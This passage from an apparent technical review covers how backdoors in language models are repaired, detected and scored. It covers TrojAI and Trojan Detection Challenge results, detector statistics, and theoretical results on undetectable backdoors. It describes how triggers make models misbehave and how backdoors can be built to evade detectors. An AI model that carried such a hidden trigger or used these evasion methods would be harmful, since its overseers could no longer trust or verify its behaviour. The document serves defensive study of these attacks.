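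W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖², where u = (I − RRᵀ)b.

This still blocks b but does not change what the layer writes along the refusal directions. NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order and corrects for drift after each one. With these edits, harmful replies rose by 6 points, a smaller increase than before.

The table compares NEEDLE with four other repairs, with results averaged over the six backdoors. CROW fine-tunes a model while penalising abrupt changes in activations from one layer to the next. BD-VAX plants backdoors in copies of the model, uses the differences between the copies to find suspicious components, then suppresses those components and fine-tunes the model. The last two columns are for Gemma only, and a negative loss means the model's test scores improved.

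| Repair | Needs the trigger | ASR, Gemma | ASR, Qwen | Ability lost | Rise in harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% | −0.8% | 1.4 points |
| Unlearning | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% | −0.7% | 6.0 points |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.8% | 19.8 points |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% | −1.6% | 6.5 points |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 4.0 points |

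NEEDLE did best, but its developers ran the comparison, and three of the competing methods were not given the trigger. It did worst on backdoors that make the model refuse, where the attack success rate on Qwen was still 12% and 16%. Removing such a backdoor conflicts with preserving the refusal directions.

NEEDLE may also suppress a backdoor without removing it. It leaves the first 11 layers unchanged, so they may still detect the trigger even though later layers can't produce the triggered behaviour. For the insult backdoor, editing every layer lowered the attack success rate from 3% to 0% but raised the loss of ability from 0.2% to 4%.

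### Training against changes in activations

Ordinary safety training never showed the sleeper agents their trigger, and text is hard to search for one. Activations change smoothly, so an optimiser can search them much more easily. Two methods from 2024, BEEAR and latent adversarial training, take advantage of this. They look for a small change δ to the model's activations that brings out bad behaviour, then train the weights θ to behave well in spite of it:

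min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x, δ), y) ].

Here x is an ordinary prompt, y is the reply the model should give, and ε limits the size of the change δ. The loss ℓ is large when the model's reply is far from y. The two steps alternate, so each round of training uses a new δ.

The defender doesn't have to find the trigger, as long as some δ has roughly the same effect inside the model as the trigger. They do have to decide what counts as bad behaviour, because a search for changes that make the model comply with harmful requests may miss a backdoor that inserts flaws into code. The search can also settle on changes that no real prompt would cause, and training against those makes the model somewhat less capable with no benefit. Kim and colleagues report that repairs that don't need the trigger, including BEEAR, have worked unevenly across models and attacks.

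### Planting backdoors to remove others

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, took a stranger approach. Their method, Locphylax, plants new backdoors in a suspect model so that an unknown one will gather with them and disappear when they do. It has three steps:

1. Choose two triggers and a harmless reply. In one experiment, the triggers were "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and the reply was "What can I say".
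2. Fine-tune the suspect model on clean examples together with examples that pair the new triggers with the reply.
3. Fine-tune it again, this time pairing the new triggers with correct answers.

The second step minimises L_inj + α·L_cluster, where L_inj is the ordinary training loss. L_cluster measures how far the final-layer activations for each new trigger are from the average for that trigger and from the average for the other one, so reducing it pulls the two sets of activations together. α brings the two losses to the same order of magnitude.

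In that experiment, the attacker's trigger was "Current year: 2024", which made the model begin its answers with "Aha". After the second step, the final-layer activations for the attacker's trigger were close to those for the planted triggers. Lin and colleagues explain this as overwriting, in which the strongly trained new reply replaces the attacker's. Correcting the planted triggers in the third step then corrects the attacker's too.

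They also disabled attention heads, small units within each layer, one at a time. Before the planting, disabling a head in the most important layer reduced the ASR of the attacker's trigger by 40% on average. After the planting, the average reduction was 94%, and the most important layer had changed from the 18th to the 4th, which the planted backdoors also relied on. This is fairly good evidence that the attacker's backdoor had come to share a mechanism with the planted ones.

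The next table gives the average ASR over three backdoors, one triggered by a word, one by a phrase and one by a paragraph. Llama's starting figure is recalculated from the three individual results, because the printed average of 94.98% doesn't match them.

| Model | Before repair | After fine-tuning on clean data | After Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.3% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
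| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% |

Accuracy hardly changed on the ordinary task, which was judging whether film reviews were positive. That task and the defender's clean training data for it made the conditions easier than they would be for a general chatbot. Lin and colleagues also tested backdoors that made the model refuse at first and then give a harmful answer. Locphylax reduced the attack success rate to 0% on two models, but the test had 26 prompts, so by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as about 11%.

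In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) took six models, each with eight backdoors, and trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning a backdoor that switched the output to German, capitals or lower case also removed one that switched it to French. Training on clean text alone had no such effect.

Two of the eight backdoors made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Their attack success rate (ASR) stayed close to 100% when Bouger and colleagues unlearned the other kinds of backdoor. This is hard to reconcile with Locphylax's success against simple fixed outputs, though Locphylax forces its planted backdoors together and Bouger and colleagues did not. Bouger and colleagues also used a sequence of three rare words for every trigger, so the models may partly have learned to ignore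 that pattern. When the researchers replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis, unlearning that backdoor still weakened the French backdoor, but unlearning the French backdoor did little to weaken the owl backdoor.

Another version of the idea assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wanted. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant and then remove a backdoor with the same aim as the suspected one, such as getting the model to comply with harmful requests. They found that two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, shifted a model's activations in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For triggers of different types, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8. Part of this similarity may arise because the backdoors produce similar replies.

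### TrojAI's scores

The formula for TrojAI's fidelity score is

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (benchmark score after / benchmark score before).

If a repair lowers the ASR from 0.95 to 0.10 and the benchmark score from 0.60 to 0.54, fidelity is 0.895 × 0.9, or 0.81. This single number can hide important differences, since a repair that leaves a tenth of the backdoor's success rate and does no damage scores 0.9, the same as one that removes the backdoor but lowers the benchmark score by a tenth. Fidelity also can't distinguish removal from suppression, because the ASR is measured only on the known trigger.

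NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024* describes the programme's language-model round, which the US standards agency NIST ran. Teams submitted repair programs, which had one hour per model to work on 21 hidden models, all versions of Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 2B. The planted backdoors had ASRs of roughly 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, and the programs received neither the triggers nor the test prompts. These are five of the seven results that Reese and colleagues list, as they stood in December 2024:

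| Entry | ASR after repair | MMLU score, backdoored models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| SRI | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| trojai-example | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| SRI and Stony Brook | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| PL-GIFT | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

The best score overstates the entry's success at removing backdoors, because fidelity counts a clean model as fully repaired. The averages imply that 9 of the 21 models were clean, so an entry that returned every model unchanged would have scored about 9/21, or 0.43. The entry called trojai-example, which seems to be the organisers' sample program, scored only slightly higher than that. The best entry's fidelity on the backdoored models alone must have been below 0.2.

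The entry with the lowest remaining attack success rate (ASR) had weakened the backdoors by badly damaging the models. Its MMLU score was 0.25, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem, and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is completely clean. Kristopher Reese, who managed the programme, told AFCEA, a military-communications association, that distillation (training a smaller model to imitate the suspect model) was a "pretty reliable" way to remove "some of the triggers". But distillation was not reliable in Lin and colleagues' comparison, where it left average attack success rates between 55% and 89%.

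A later contest, the Anti-BAD Challenge, had better results. Its *Tasks and Application Scenarios* required entrants to repair language models without the training data, any knowledge of the triggers, or a clean model for comparison. Scores combined usefulness with resistance to the backdoor. In the final results (2026), the winner scored 91.0 out of 100, compared with 87.5 for models trained on clean data and 81.2 for averaging the weights of several backdoored models. But entrants submitted the models' answers rather than the repaired models, so a filter that caught triggered inputs or rewrote bad answers could have scored as well as removing the backdoor.

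### Who can check a repair

A company that repairs a downloaded model without finding its trigger can't measure the attack success rate (ASR). The model will behave normally in the company's tests after the repair, as it did before.

An investigator who has recovered a trigger is better off, but the string may be only a loose approximation that happens to work, as was sometimes the case with Microsoft's scanner. After unlearning such a string, the investigator would measure an ASR near zero for it but would not know whether the attacker's trigger still works. They should at least test shorter, longer and misspelt versions. They should also test with every kind of prompt the model will handle, because a test on only general requests would have missed the two coding backdoors that survived unlearning in Gemma.

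The defender could plant a backdoor of their own before the repair and check afterwards that it is gone. This would be only weak evidence that the unknown backdoor is gone too. Bouger and colleagues found that repair removed most of the backdoors they planted but not "MY NAME IS BOB". They also found that a backdoor's ASR stayed high for much of the repair, then dropped suddenly once the model's activations had changed enough. A defender who stops slightly too early may therefore have barely weakened the unknown backdoor, with no sign that more training was needed.

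Running a detector on the repaired model provides some evidence that the backdoor is gone. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the repair failed, and the detector catches 88% of backdoored models and never flags a clean one. A clean result lowers the chance that a backdoor remains to about 5%. But the 88% would come from tests on unrepaired models, and a repair may erase the signs a detector relies on without removing the backdoor, as happened when researchers reset the weights that one trigger-finding method uses.

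### Repairing every model

A defender may not need to detect a backdoor before trying to remove it. If a repair takes little compute and doesn't harm the model, they can apply it to every model they download, including those with backdoors that every detector misses. For some restricted kinds of model, there are proofs that repair without detection can work.

If 2 million public models were repaired, damage to clean models would probably be a bigger problem than computing time. At TrojAI's limit of an hour per model, the repairs would take about 230 years of machine time, which a large company could spread over many machines. But if one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the repair works 95% of the time, about 1,050 clean models go through it for every backdoor removed. Losing 0.5% of each model's ability might be acceptable, but CROW's 15% loss and its rise in harmful replies would not be.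 The losses are also hard to predict. In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, the extra training on web text lowered the MMLU score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 74.7 to 70.0, but lowered that of a Llama model of the same size by less than one point.

The repairs with the smallest losses in Kim and colleagues' tests either required the trigger or left much of the backdoor working. Locphylax is the main exception so far, but it has to plant two backdoors in every clean model it treats. The defender knows those triggers and can test them, but can't test every variant. Any repair also changes the weights, so they no longer match the publisher's signed fingerprint. Whoever made the repair then has to vouch for the new version.

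A defender who repairs everything also doesn't learn whether there was a backdoor, whether anyone used it, or which supplier to stop trusting. A blind repair is still worth doing for a single important model from a doubtful source, if the model passes its ordinary tests afterwards. If the backdoor came from fine-tuning and the original model is trustworthy, it is safer to discard the suspect weights and fine-tune the original again on trusted data. This removes the backdoor without anyone having to know its trigger.

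## How detectors are judged, and why attack success is a different measure

A paper about planting backdoors might report that a trigger works on 99% of the inputs that contain it, while a paper about detection might report that a detector catches 99% of backdoored models. One figure can't be calculated from the other, because the first is a share of inputs and the second is a share of models.

### Two kinds of report

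A detection rate describes how well a procedure works when the investigator doesn't know whether a model has a backdoor, whereas an attack success rate (ASR) describes a single known backdoor.

| | Attack success rate | Detection rate and false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One known backdoor in one model | A procedure applied to many models |
| Unit | An input containing the trigger | Usually a model |
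| Needed to measure it | The trigger | Models known to be backdoored and models known to be clean |
| Comparison | The same model on trigger-free inputs | The same procedure on clean models |
| Meaning of a high figure | The trigger works reliably | The procedure catches most backdoors like those in the test |

Clean models are essential because a detector that flagged everything would have a detection rate of 100%.

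The difference in units also affects how much evidence supports a figure. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports how 75 backdoored language models responded to 1,000 trigger-free prompts each. Fifty-nine never produced the target behaviour, and none produced it more than five times, so each model's false trigger rate was at most 0.5%. All 75,000 replies came from backdoored models, so collecting more of them would not show how many clean models a detector would wrongly flag. If a detector is tested on ten models with 1,000 prompts each, its measured accuracy is based on only ten verdicts.

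### Strong backdoors can be easy or hard to detect

A backdoor with an ASR of 99% can be very easy or very hard to detect, as the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge showed. In one part of the competition, entrants planted backdoors in 200 classifiers of handwritten digits and tried to make them hard to detect. The organisers, Mazeika and colleagues, required every backdoor to have an ASR above 97%. They then ran three detectors on each entry and recorded the highest AUROC. This was 0.94 for ordinary backdoors but between 0.49 and 0.54 for the top three entries, about the same as guessing.

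The scoring was flawed because it rewarded entrants for pushing two of the detectors below 0.5, and a detector that does worse than chance becomes useful again if someone reverses its scores. Mazeika and colleagues say that, even allowing for this, the winning entries were harder to detect than the organisers' own backdoors.

In the final round, they used one of the leading methods to build 1,000 new digit classifiers, half of them backdoored. Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 0.60 on these, and ABS had 0.49. Two teams with new detectors reached 1.00 on the same models. The models' attack success rates were the same for every detector, so they could not have predicted which detectors would do well.

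A weak backdoor might be harder to detect than a strong one, because it needs fewer poisoned examples and may change the model less. An attacker may be satisfied with a low attack success rate (ASR) if the model has many users or will receive the trigger many times. TrojAI's tests normally left out models with weak backdoors, because the evaluators required a backdoor to work well. Reese and colleagues describe a separate study that used some of the rejected models.

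The study first looked at question-answering models from August 2023. To be included in the original test, backdoored models had to score above 0.75 on triggered questions, using a measure that gives partial credit for answers that overlap the attacker's. Most of the models rejected under this rule scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The evaluators ran every team's detectors on the rejected models. Although the detectors were built for strong backdoors, they worked almost as well on these weaker ones, with a median fall in AUROC of less than 0.05.

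The results were different for language models from April 2024. The original test required every trigger in a model to have an ASR above 95%, and four teams' detectors achieved a perfect AUROC of 1.00. On 12 models whose triggers all fell below 95%, the four detectors' results varied widely, and the worst did roughly as well as guessing. Both test sets had only 12 models, so a few changes in the ranking could move the AUROC a long way, but a fall from perfect to guessing is still too large to ignore.

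In one of TrojAI's reinforcement-learning rounds, by contrast, detectors did slightly worse on models with higher attack success rates (ASRs). They were right about 85% of the time on those models and 89% on the rest, although the margins of error overlap. Together, these results don't support using ASR to measure how detectable a backdoor is.

### How TrojAI ran its tests

TrojAI's evaluators built 19,264 models during the programme, about half of them backdoored. For most rounds, they divided the models into three sets. Teams could download the training set to build their detectors. The test set stayed on a NIST server, where teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs that ran without internet access. The evaluators kept the third set, the holdout, for later checks.

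Because the test models were hidden, nobody could examine them by hand and submit the answers as a detector's output. But a team could submit a new version about every 12 hours, see its score, and keep the changes that raised it. This could gradually fit the detector to the test set, even though the team never saw the models. The holdout set was meant to expose this, because such a detector should do noticeably worse on it.

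The evaluators also made the training sets smaller over time. In June 2020, teams got 1,000 training models and were tested on 100. In October 2024, they got 11 and were tested on 136. Some rounds provided only one clean model and one backdoored model. The smaller sets are closer to what a company faces when it has downloaded a model and has few or no similar models that it knows to be clean or backdoored.

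Before TrojAI switched to AUROC, it ranked detectors by cross entropy. If a detector gives a model a probability p of being backdoored, and y is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, the cross entropy is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

Answering 0.5 for every model gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69, and teams had to get their average loss below about half of that to succeed in an early round. If a detector gives a clean model a 0.999 probability of having a backdoor, the loss for that model is 6.9. At a probability of 0.9 the loss is only 2.3, although a threshold of 0.5 would flag the model in both cases.

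In a round on malware classifiers, one team submitted a detector that gave every model a probability of being backdoored of either 0 or 0.92. It had the lowest cross entropy in the round, 0.147, and an AUROC of 0.958. Another version from the same team had the best AUROC, 0.992, but a cross entropy of 0.244. Ranking by cross entropy therefore favoured the version that was worse at telling backdoored models from clean ones. AUROC avoids this problem, though well-calibrated probabilities still matter to anyone deciding what to do about a particular model.

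AUROC can also hide a difference that matters in practice. Imagine two detectors:

- Detector A scores 90% of backdoored models above every clean model and the other 10% below every clean model.
- Detector B scores 10% of clean models above every backdoored model and the other 90% below every backdoored model.

Detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.9. With a suitable threshold, A catches 90% of backdoored models with no false alarms. B can't catch any without flagging at least 10% of clean models. A model hub could use A straight away, but B would produce more false alarms than its staff could check.

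### How detectors did on unfamiliar models

To test how far detectors had specialised, the evaluators took those submitted in three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) and ran each on the models from the other two rounds. This was a mild test, since all three rounds used classifiers of synthetic traffic signs, but many detectors failed it. One from Arm and the University of California, San Diego did well on the December models it was built for but poorly on those from August and February. None of the December detectors did well on the February models.

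The Purdue and Rutgers team improved from round to round, evidently helped by seeing more kinds of model. By February, it had detectors that did well on the February and August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

In the February round, three of the same team's early submissions overfitted, doing very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models. The next version did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets, which was enough to beat the round. The evaluators didn't find that detectors in this round did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions seem to have done little harm.

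Across many rounds, the evaluators also studied which properties of a model affected the detectors' accuracy. Switching between well-known architectures often made little difference, while training settings, such as the number of passes through the data, often made more. A detector tested on many architectures but few training settings could therefore look more general than it is.

Moving techniques between kinds of AI was harder still. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that worked on images often failed on text, and that teams had to do substantial work to adapt to each new domain. Even two rounds on language models gave very different results. In the April 2024 round, the target behaviours were fixed replies, and the evaluators noticed that the models had also memorised their triggers, which made the backdoors easy to detect. Given the word "mercury", one model would continue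 with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger.

The evaluators then developed less obvious target behaviours. In one, the model answers the question correctly and then advertises an invented product related to the question. Teams next faced language models in October 2024, six months after four teams had achieved perfect scores. This time their detectors had AUROCs below 0.6, and their cross entropy was above 1.0, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time.

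### Combining detectors

Combining detectors should help if they make different mistakes. To test this, the evaluators merged the detectors' scores from the first nine rounds using a penalised linear regression and a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier). In all nine rounds, at least one combination had a lower cross entropy than the best single detector on the test models, but this was true in only five rounds on the holdout models.

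The combinations were also less stable. Between the test and holdout sets, the cross entropy of the best single detector changed by 14% on average, compared with 51% for the regression and 60% for the support vector machine. In the question-answering round, the support vector machine's cross entropy rose from 0.33 to 0.70, slightly worse than assigning every model a probability of 0.5. The evaluators suspect overfitting. They also found that the detectors' scores were strongly correlated, so many of the detectors may have been making the same mistakes.

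A second study had better results with random forests, which combine many decision trees. In the December 2020 round, a forest using 17 detectors from three teams had a cross entropy of 0.148 on the holdout models. A forest using only five detectors, chosen partly for how much they differed, did about as well, at 0.149. The best forest limited to a single team's detectors scored 0.233. In a sentiment-classification round, combining two teams' detectors gave 0.203, compared with 0.280 for the better team alone.

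This is good evidence that different approaches complement each other. But all these figures are cross entropies, so some of the improvement may come from better-calibrated probabilities rather than better separation of clean and backdoored models.

### Whether a recovered trigger has to match

Competitions also have to decide what counts as finding a trigger. A recovered string or patch might match the one the attacker planted, or it might only have the same effect.

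In 2022, Mazeika and colleagues scored trigger recovery by how much the predicted patch overlapped the planted one. A patch that worked perfectly in another part of the image would have scored zero. They note that a perfect score may be unrealistic because planting one trigger can accidentally create others, though they had trained their models to ignore incorrect triggers. Competition entrants did much better at naming the class the trigger led to. The winner was right for 98.6% of models, compared with 55.7% for Neural Cleanse. Most winning teams used different methods for different types of model, so it is unclear whether a single detector could have done as well.

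The 2023 challenge moved to language models. NeurIPS's *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023) describes one track for finding triggers in a backdoored model and another for getting a safety-trained model to misbehave. In the first track, each model had 1,000 planted triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, 2024). Entrants received all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. Entrants knew that every model was backdoored, so the contest did not test detection.

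The organisers used two scores, both based on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 1 how many short runs of words two texts share. The first, recall, compares the predicted triggers with the planted ones. If Y_i is the set of planted triggers for target i and X_i is the set of predictions, then

Recall_i = (1/|Y_i|) Σ_{y in Y_i} max_{x in X_i} BLEU(x, y).

For each planted trigger, this takes the most similar prediction, then averages the results. The second score, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), measures only whether the predictions work. If G_i is what the model writes after a predicted trigger and T_i is the target string, then

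REASR = (1/N) Σ BLEU(G_i, T_i),

where N is the number of predictions. An entry's final score was the average of recall and REASR, so matching the planted triggers and finding strings that worked counted equally.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many entrants had a REASR close to 1.0, while the best recall was about 0.17. Random guesses written in the style of the known triggers had a recall of 0.14, because short texts share some words by chance. Entrants could therefore make the model produce almost any target, but had learned almost nothing about the triggers the attacker had planted. An entry with a recall of 0.17 and a REASR of 1.0 would still have received a final score of 0.585.

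Neither score is quite what an investigator needs. Recall heavily penalises a method for missing some of a target's triggers. A method that recovered one of the ten triggers exactly for every target, and nothing resembling the other nine, would have a recall of 0.1. That is lower than random guessing achieves, although any one of those triggers would prove that the model was backdoored.

REASR overstates how well a detector works because it doesn't include a clean model for comparison. Without one, a string that produces the target behaviour could be a natural trigger or a jailbreak rather than the planted trigger.

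Which score matters more depends on how the recovered trigger will be used. Any string that works shows that a model can be made to misbehave, but searching logs for past attacks requires a string close to the original trigger. Later contests have continued to use both scores. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes one for code-writing models, in which entrants received the malicious code that each trigger produces and had to find triggers of up to ten tokens.

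### From test results to a real collection of models

Most tests use about as many backdoored models as clean ones, but in a public collection nearly all the models are probably clean. A much larger share of the models flagged there would therefore be false alarms.

The fast weight detector built by Zeng and colleagues had a detection rate of 91.4% and a false positive rate of 9.7%. Suppose a hub uses it to scan 10,000 models, 100 of them backdoored. It would flag about 91 of the backdoored models and about 960 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 9% of the flagged models would be backdoored.

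In general, if a share π of models is backdoored, the detection rate is d and the false positive rate is f, then the share of flagged models that are really backdoored is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

In the detector's own test, 32 of the 35 models it flagged (91%) were backdoored, but more than half of all the models in that test were backdoored. If only one model in a thousand were backdoored, fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct at the same error rates.

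The scan would still help the hub decide where to look next. About nine of the 8,949 models it did not flag would be backdoored, so a model that passed would have about a 0.1% chance of having a backdoor, down from 1%. The hub could then run a slower detector on the flagged models. If that detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 47% of the models flagged by both would be backdoored. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because the scores of TrojAI's detectors were strongly correlated.

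For half the flagged models to be backdoored after a single scan, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.9%. Showing that a detector is this accurate takes many clean models. The 3/n rule gives a rough upper limit on the false positive rate of a detector that raises no false alarms on n clean models. The exact limit, also at 95% confidence, is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Microsoft's trigger scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, so the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 21%. (The 3/n rule, which is less accurate for small samples, gives 23%.) *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes this result as zero false positives, which is correct but easy to mistake for a false positive rate of zero.

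The next table shows how the limit falls as the number of clean models grows. The last column gives the share of flagged models that would be backdoored if the false positive rate were at its limit, the detection rate were 90%, and one model in a hundred were backdoored.

| Clean models tested, none flagged | Highest plausible false positive rate | Flagged models that are backdoored, at that rate |
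|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 4% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 24% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 75% |

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report 100% accuracy for their adapter detector, with 50 clean test adapters in each of three model families. Pooling the families would lower the upper limit on the false positive rate from 5.8% to 2%, but only if that rate is the same in all three. The formula also assumes that the clean models are independent, so fifty copies of one model fine-tuned in the same way are weaker evidence than fifty models from different makers.

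Detection rates are uncertain too. The 88% for Microsoft's scanner comes from only 41 backdoored models, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 95%.

### What a detection report should state

Two detectors can have the same headline figure and be useful to quite different people. To compare them, a reader needs to know at least the following:

- What access the detector needs. It may require the weights, the probabilities of each token or only the replies, and it may also need a reference model or a set of models of known status. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues fitted their detector on 500 adapters per model family, which most people who download an adapter don't have.
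- Which triggers and target behaviours it assumes. Microsoft's scanner, for example, relies on the model repeating its poisoned training data, which the Harry Potter model built by Haselhorst and colleagues hardly ever did.
- How many clean models the researchers tested, and where they came from. The set should include ordinary fine-tuned models and, if possible, models with natural triggers, since these are the likeliest to cause false alarms.
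- The threshold, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the test results. Detection and false positive rates at that threshold should appear alongside the AUROC.
- How often the detector gives no answer, and how the researchers counted those cases. GPT-6 Astra's low false positive rate in Zeng and colleagues' test would be misleading without the fact that it never declared a checkpoint clean. When a TrojAI detector returned no usable score, the evaluators who combined detectors entered 0.5.
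- The time and hardware needed for each model. At 13 minutes per model, BAIT's average on smaller language models, scanning 2 million models would take about 49 years of machine time.
- Results on kinds of backdoor that the detector's developers did not use to build or adjust it. These need their own figures, because an average over familiar and unfamiliar backdoors can hide a complete failure on the unfamiliar ones.
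- Results against an attacker who knows how the detector works. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) reports that one detector's accuracy on a dataset fell from 100% to 0% when the researchers planted the backdoors in a way meant to avoid detection. Developers who have not run such a test should say so, since their figures apply only to attackers who aren't trying to hide.

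## What theory says can and cannot be detected

However many models researchers test a detector on, someone could still build a backdoor unlike any in those models. Proofs can cover every attacker or detector of a certain kind, but only under assumptions that may not hold for real models.

### What "undetectable" means

Researchers sometimes call a backdoor stealthy because it got past a few particular detectors. The theoretical definition is much stricter. It compares an honest way of training a model with one that plants a backdoor. A detector receives a model made in one of these two ways and either flags it or doesn't. Its advantage is

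|P(flags a backdoored model) − P(flags an honest model)|,

which is the gap between its detection rate and its false positive rate. A backdoor is undetectable to a class of detectors if every detector in that class has an advantage close to zero.

The class depends on what the detectors can see and how much they can compute:

| Kind of undetectability | What the detector sees | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
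| Black-box | Answers to its queries | Polynomial time |
| White-box, computational | The complete model, including its weights | Polynomial time |
| White-box, statistical | The complete model, including its weights | Unlimited |

A polynomial-time detector's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which excludes most brute-force searches. Statistical undetectability requires honest and backdoored training to produce nearly the same distribution of models. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest possible gap between the rates at which any detector flags backdoored and honest models. If the distance is 0.02, a detector that flags 5% of honest models can flag at most 7% of backdoored ones.

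*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector can find certain backdoors, even with all of the model's weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proved that, in a restricted class of deep networks, a trainer can plant backdoors that even someone with unlimited computing power cannot detect. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that Choudhary and colleagues have extended the first kind of backdoor, which is undetectable only to efficient detectors, to pretrained image classifiers.

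These results rule out a detector that catches every backdoor. They don't imply that a typical backdoor is hard to find, because the attacker has to build the model in a special way to guarantee that its backdoor is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectability, since earlier researchers had found statistical traces of it.

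### A game between an attacker and a defender

A defender may have an easier time judging a particular input than judging a whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs, D, and an original function, f, that labels every input 0 or 1. The function must come from an agreed class, such as decision trees up to a certain size.
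2. The trigger, x*, is drawn at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function, f*, from the same class. It must give x* a different label from f, but can disagree with f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with a probability of 50%, and has to decide which.

The defender sees the function's complete description and can draw more inputs from D to see how the function labels them.

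The defender can do better than guessing only because the trigger is random. Suppose the agreed class contains every function that labels exactly one input 1 and all the others 0. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose an f that labels only the trigger 1, and an f* that labels only some other random input 1. Either way, the defender would receive a function that labels one input 1, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess. Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, so a defence that succeeds in this game may not protect against them.

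If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, a measure of flexibility equal to the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of rules that flag every payment above some limit has a VC dimension of 1. Depending on the limit, such a rule can flag or pass a payment of $100, but no such rule can flag the smaller of two payments and pass the larger.

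For a class with VC dimension d, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender predicts what label the suspicious input should have. They draw about 1/(5ε) inputs, label them with the function they received, and run a learning algorithm on these examples. A sample of this size has at most about a one-in-five chance of including an input on which f and f* disagree. The defender repeats the prediction with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and reports a backdoor if the vote differs from the function's own label. With d = 100 and ε = 1 in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs and the defender wins about 99.8% of the time, but if ε rises to 1 in 1,000, each sample has only about 200 inputs and the guarantee no longer holds.

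A rarer backdoor is harder to find by testing outputs but easier to defend against in this game, because the defender already has the suspicious input and the backdoor is less likely to contaminate the samples. But large neural networks have enormous VC dimensions. If a network's VC dimension were a billion, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

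The learning algorithm behind this result can also take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that every class that is efficiently learnable in the standard "probably approximately correct" (PAC) sense is also efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently learnable in this sense if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random labelled examples to find a rule that is, with high probability, rarely wrong.

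A defender can sometimes detect backdoors even in functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a large collection of random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker can't find a backdoored function f* close enough to the original function f, so the defender wins easily. The proof assumes that programs can query a shared random function, and Christiano and colleagues only conjecture that an equally practical example exists without one.

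Decision trees are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, which lead along a branch to a label. The defender only has to count the questions on the input's branch. If a tree has 1,000 branches and the inputs are uniformly random, fewer than one input in a million reaches a branch with 30 or more questions. The trigger can't be on a short branch in both f and f*, because the two trees would then disagree on too many other inputs. It is also unlikely to be on a long branch in f, because it was drawn at random. The trigger is therefore probably on a long branch in f*, so an unusually long branch is good evidence of a backdoor.

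Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reaches its answer. Monitoring a language model's activations has a similar aim, but a trigger does not always produce rare activity. Thomas Read found a logical formula in which the trigger produces no unusual pattern at any single step, although rewriting the formula exposes it.

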